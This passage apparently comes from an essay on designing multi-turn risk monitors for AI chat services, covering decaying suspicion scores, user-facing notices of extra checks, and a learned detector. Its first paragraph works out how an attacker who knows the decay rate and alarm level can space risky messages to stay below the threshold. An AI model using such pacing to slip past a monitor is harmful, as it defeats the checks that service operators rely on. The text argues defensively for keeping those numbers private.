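Publishing the decay rate and the alarm level would be a much bigger mistake than publishing an end date, which reveals neither number. With λ at 0.8 and the alarm at 1, an attacker who repeatedly sends one risky message followed by k − 1 harmless ones stays below the alarm as long as each risky message scores less than 1 − 0.8ᵏ. If he sends one risky message every eight turns, each can score 0.83. Without the decay, the second such message would set off the alarm.

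The engineer can leave both numbers out of the notice: "Extra checks apply to this account until Friday. New flagged activity may extend them." Inside a chat, the notice could be "This limit applies to the rest of this conversation." With either notice, she would learn what to expect without being told the trigger. The company might hesitate to mention a limit that would disappear in a new chat, but an attacker will try opening one anyway.

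*DeepContext* (2026) describes a detector that learns from examples how to carry risk from turn to turn, instead of using a fixed λ. Such a detector may judge better when an old remark still matters, but nobody can use a formula to calculate how many messages the suspicion will take to fade, so it is difficult to give the user an honest estimate. The company can still set an outer limit, such as the end of the conversation or thirty days, and tell the user what it is.
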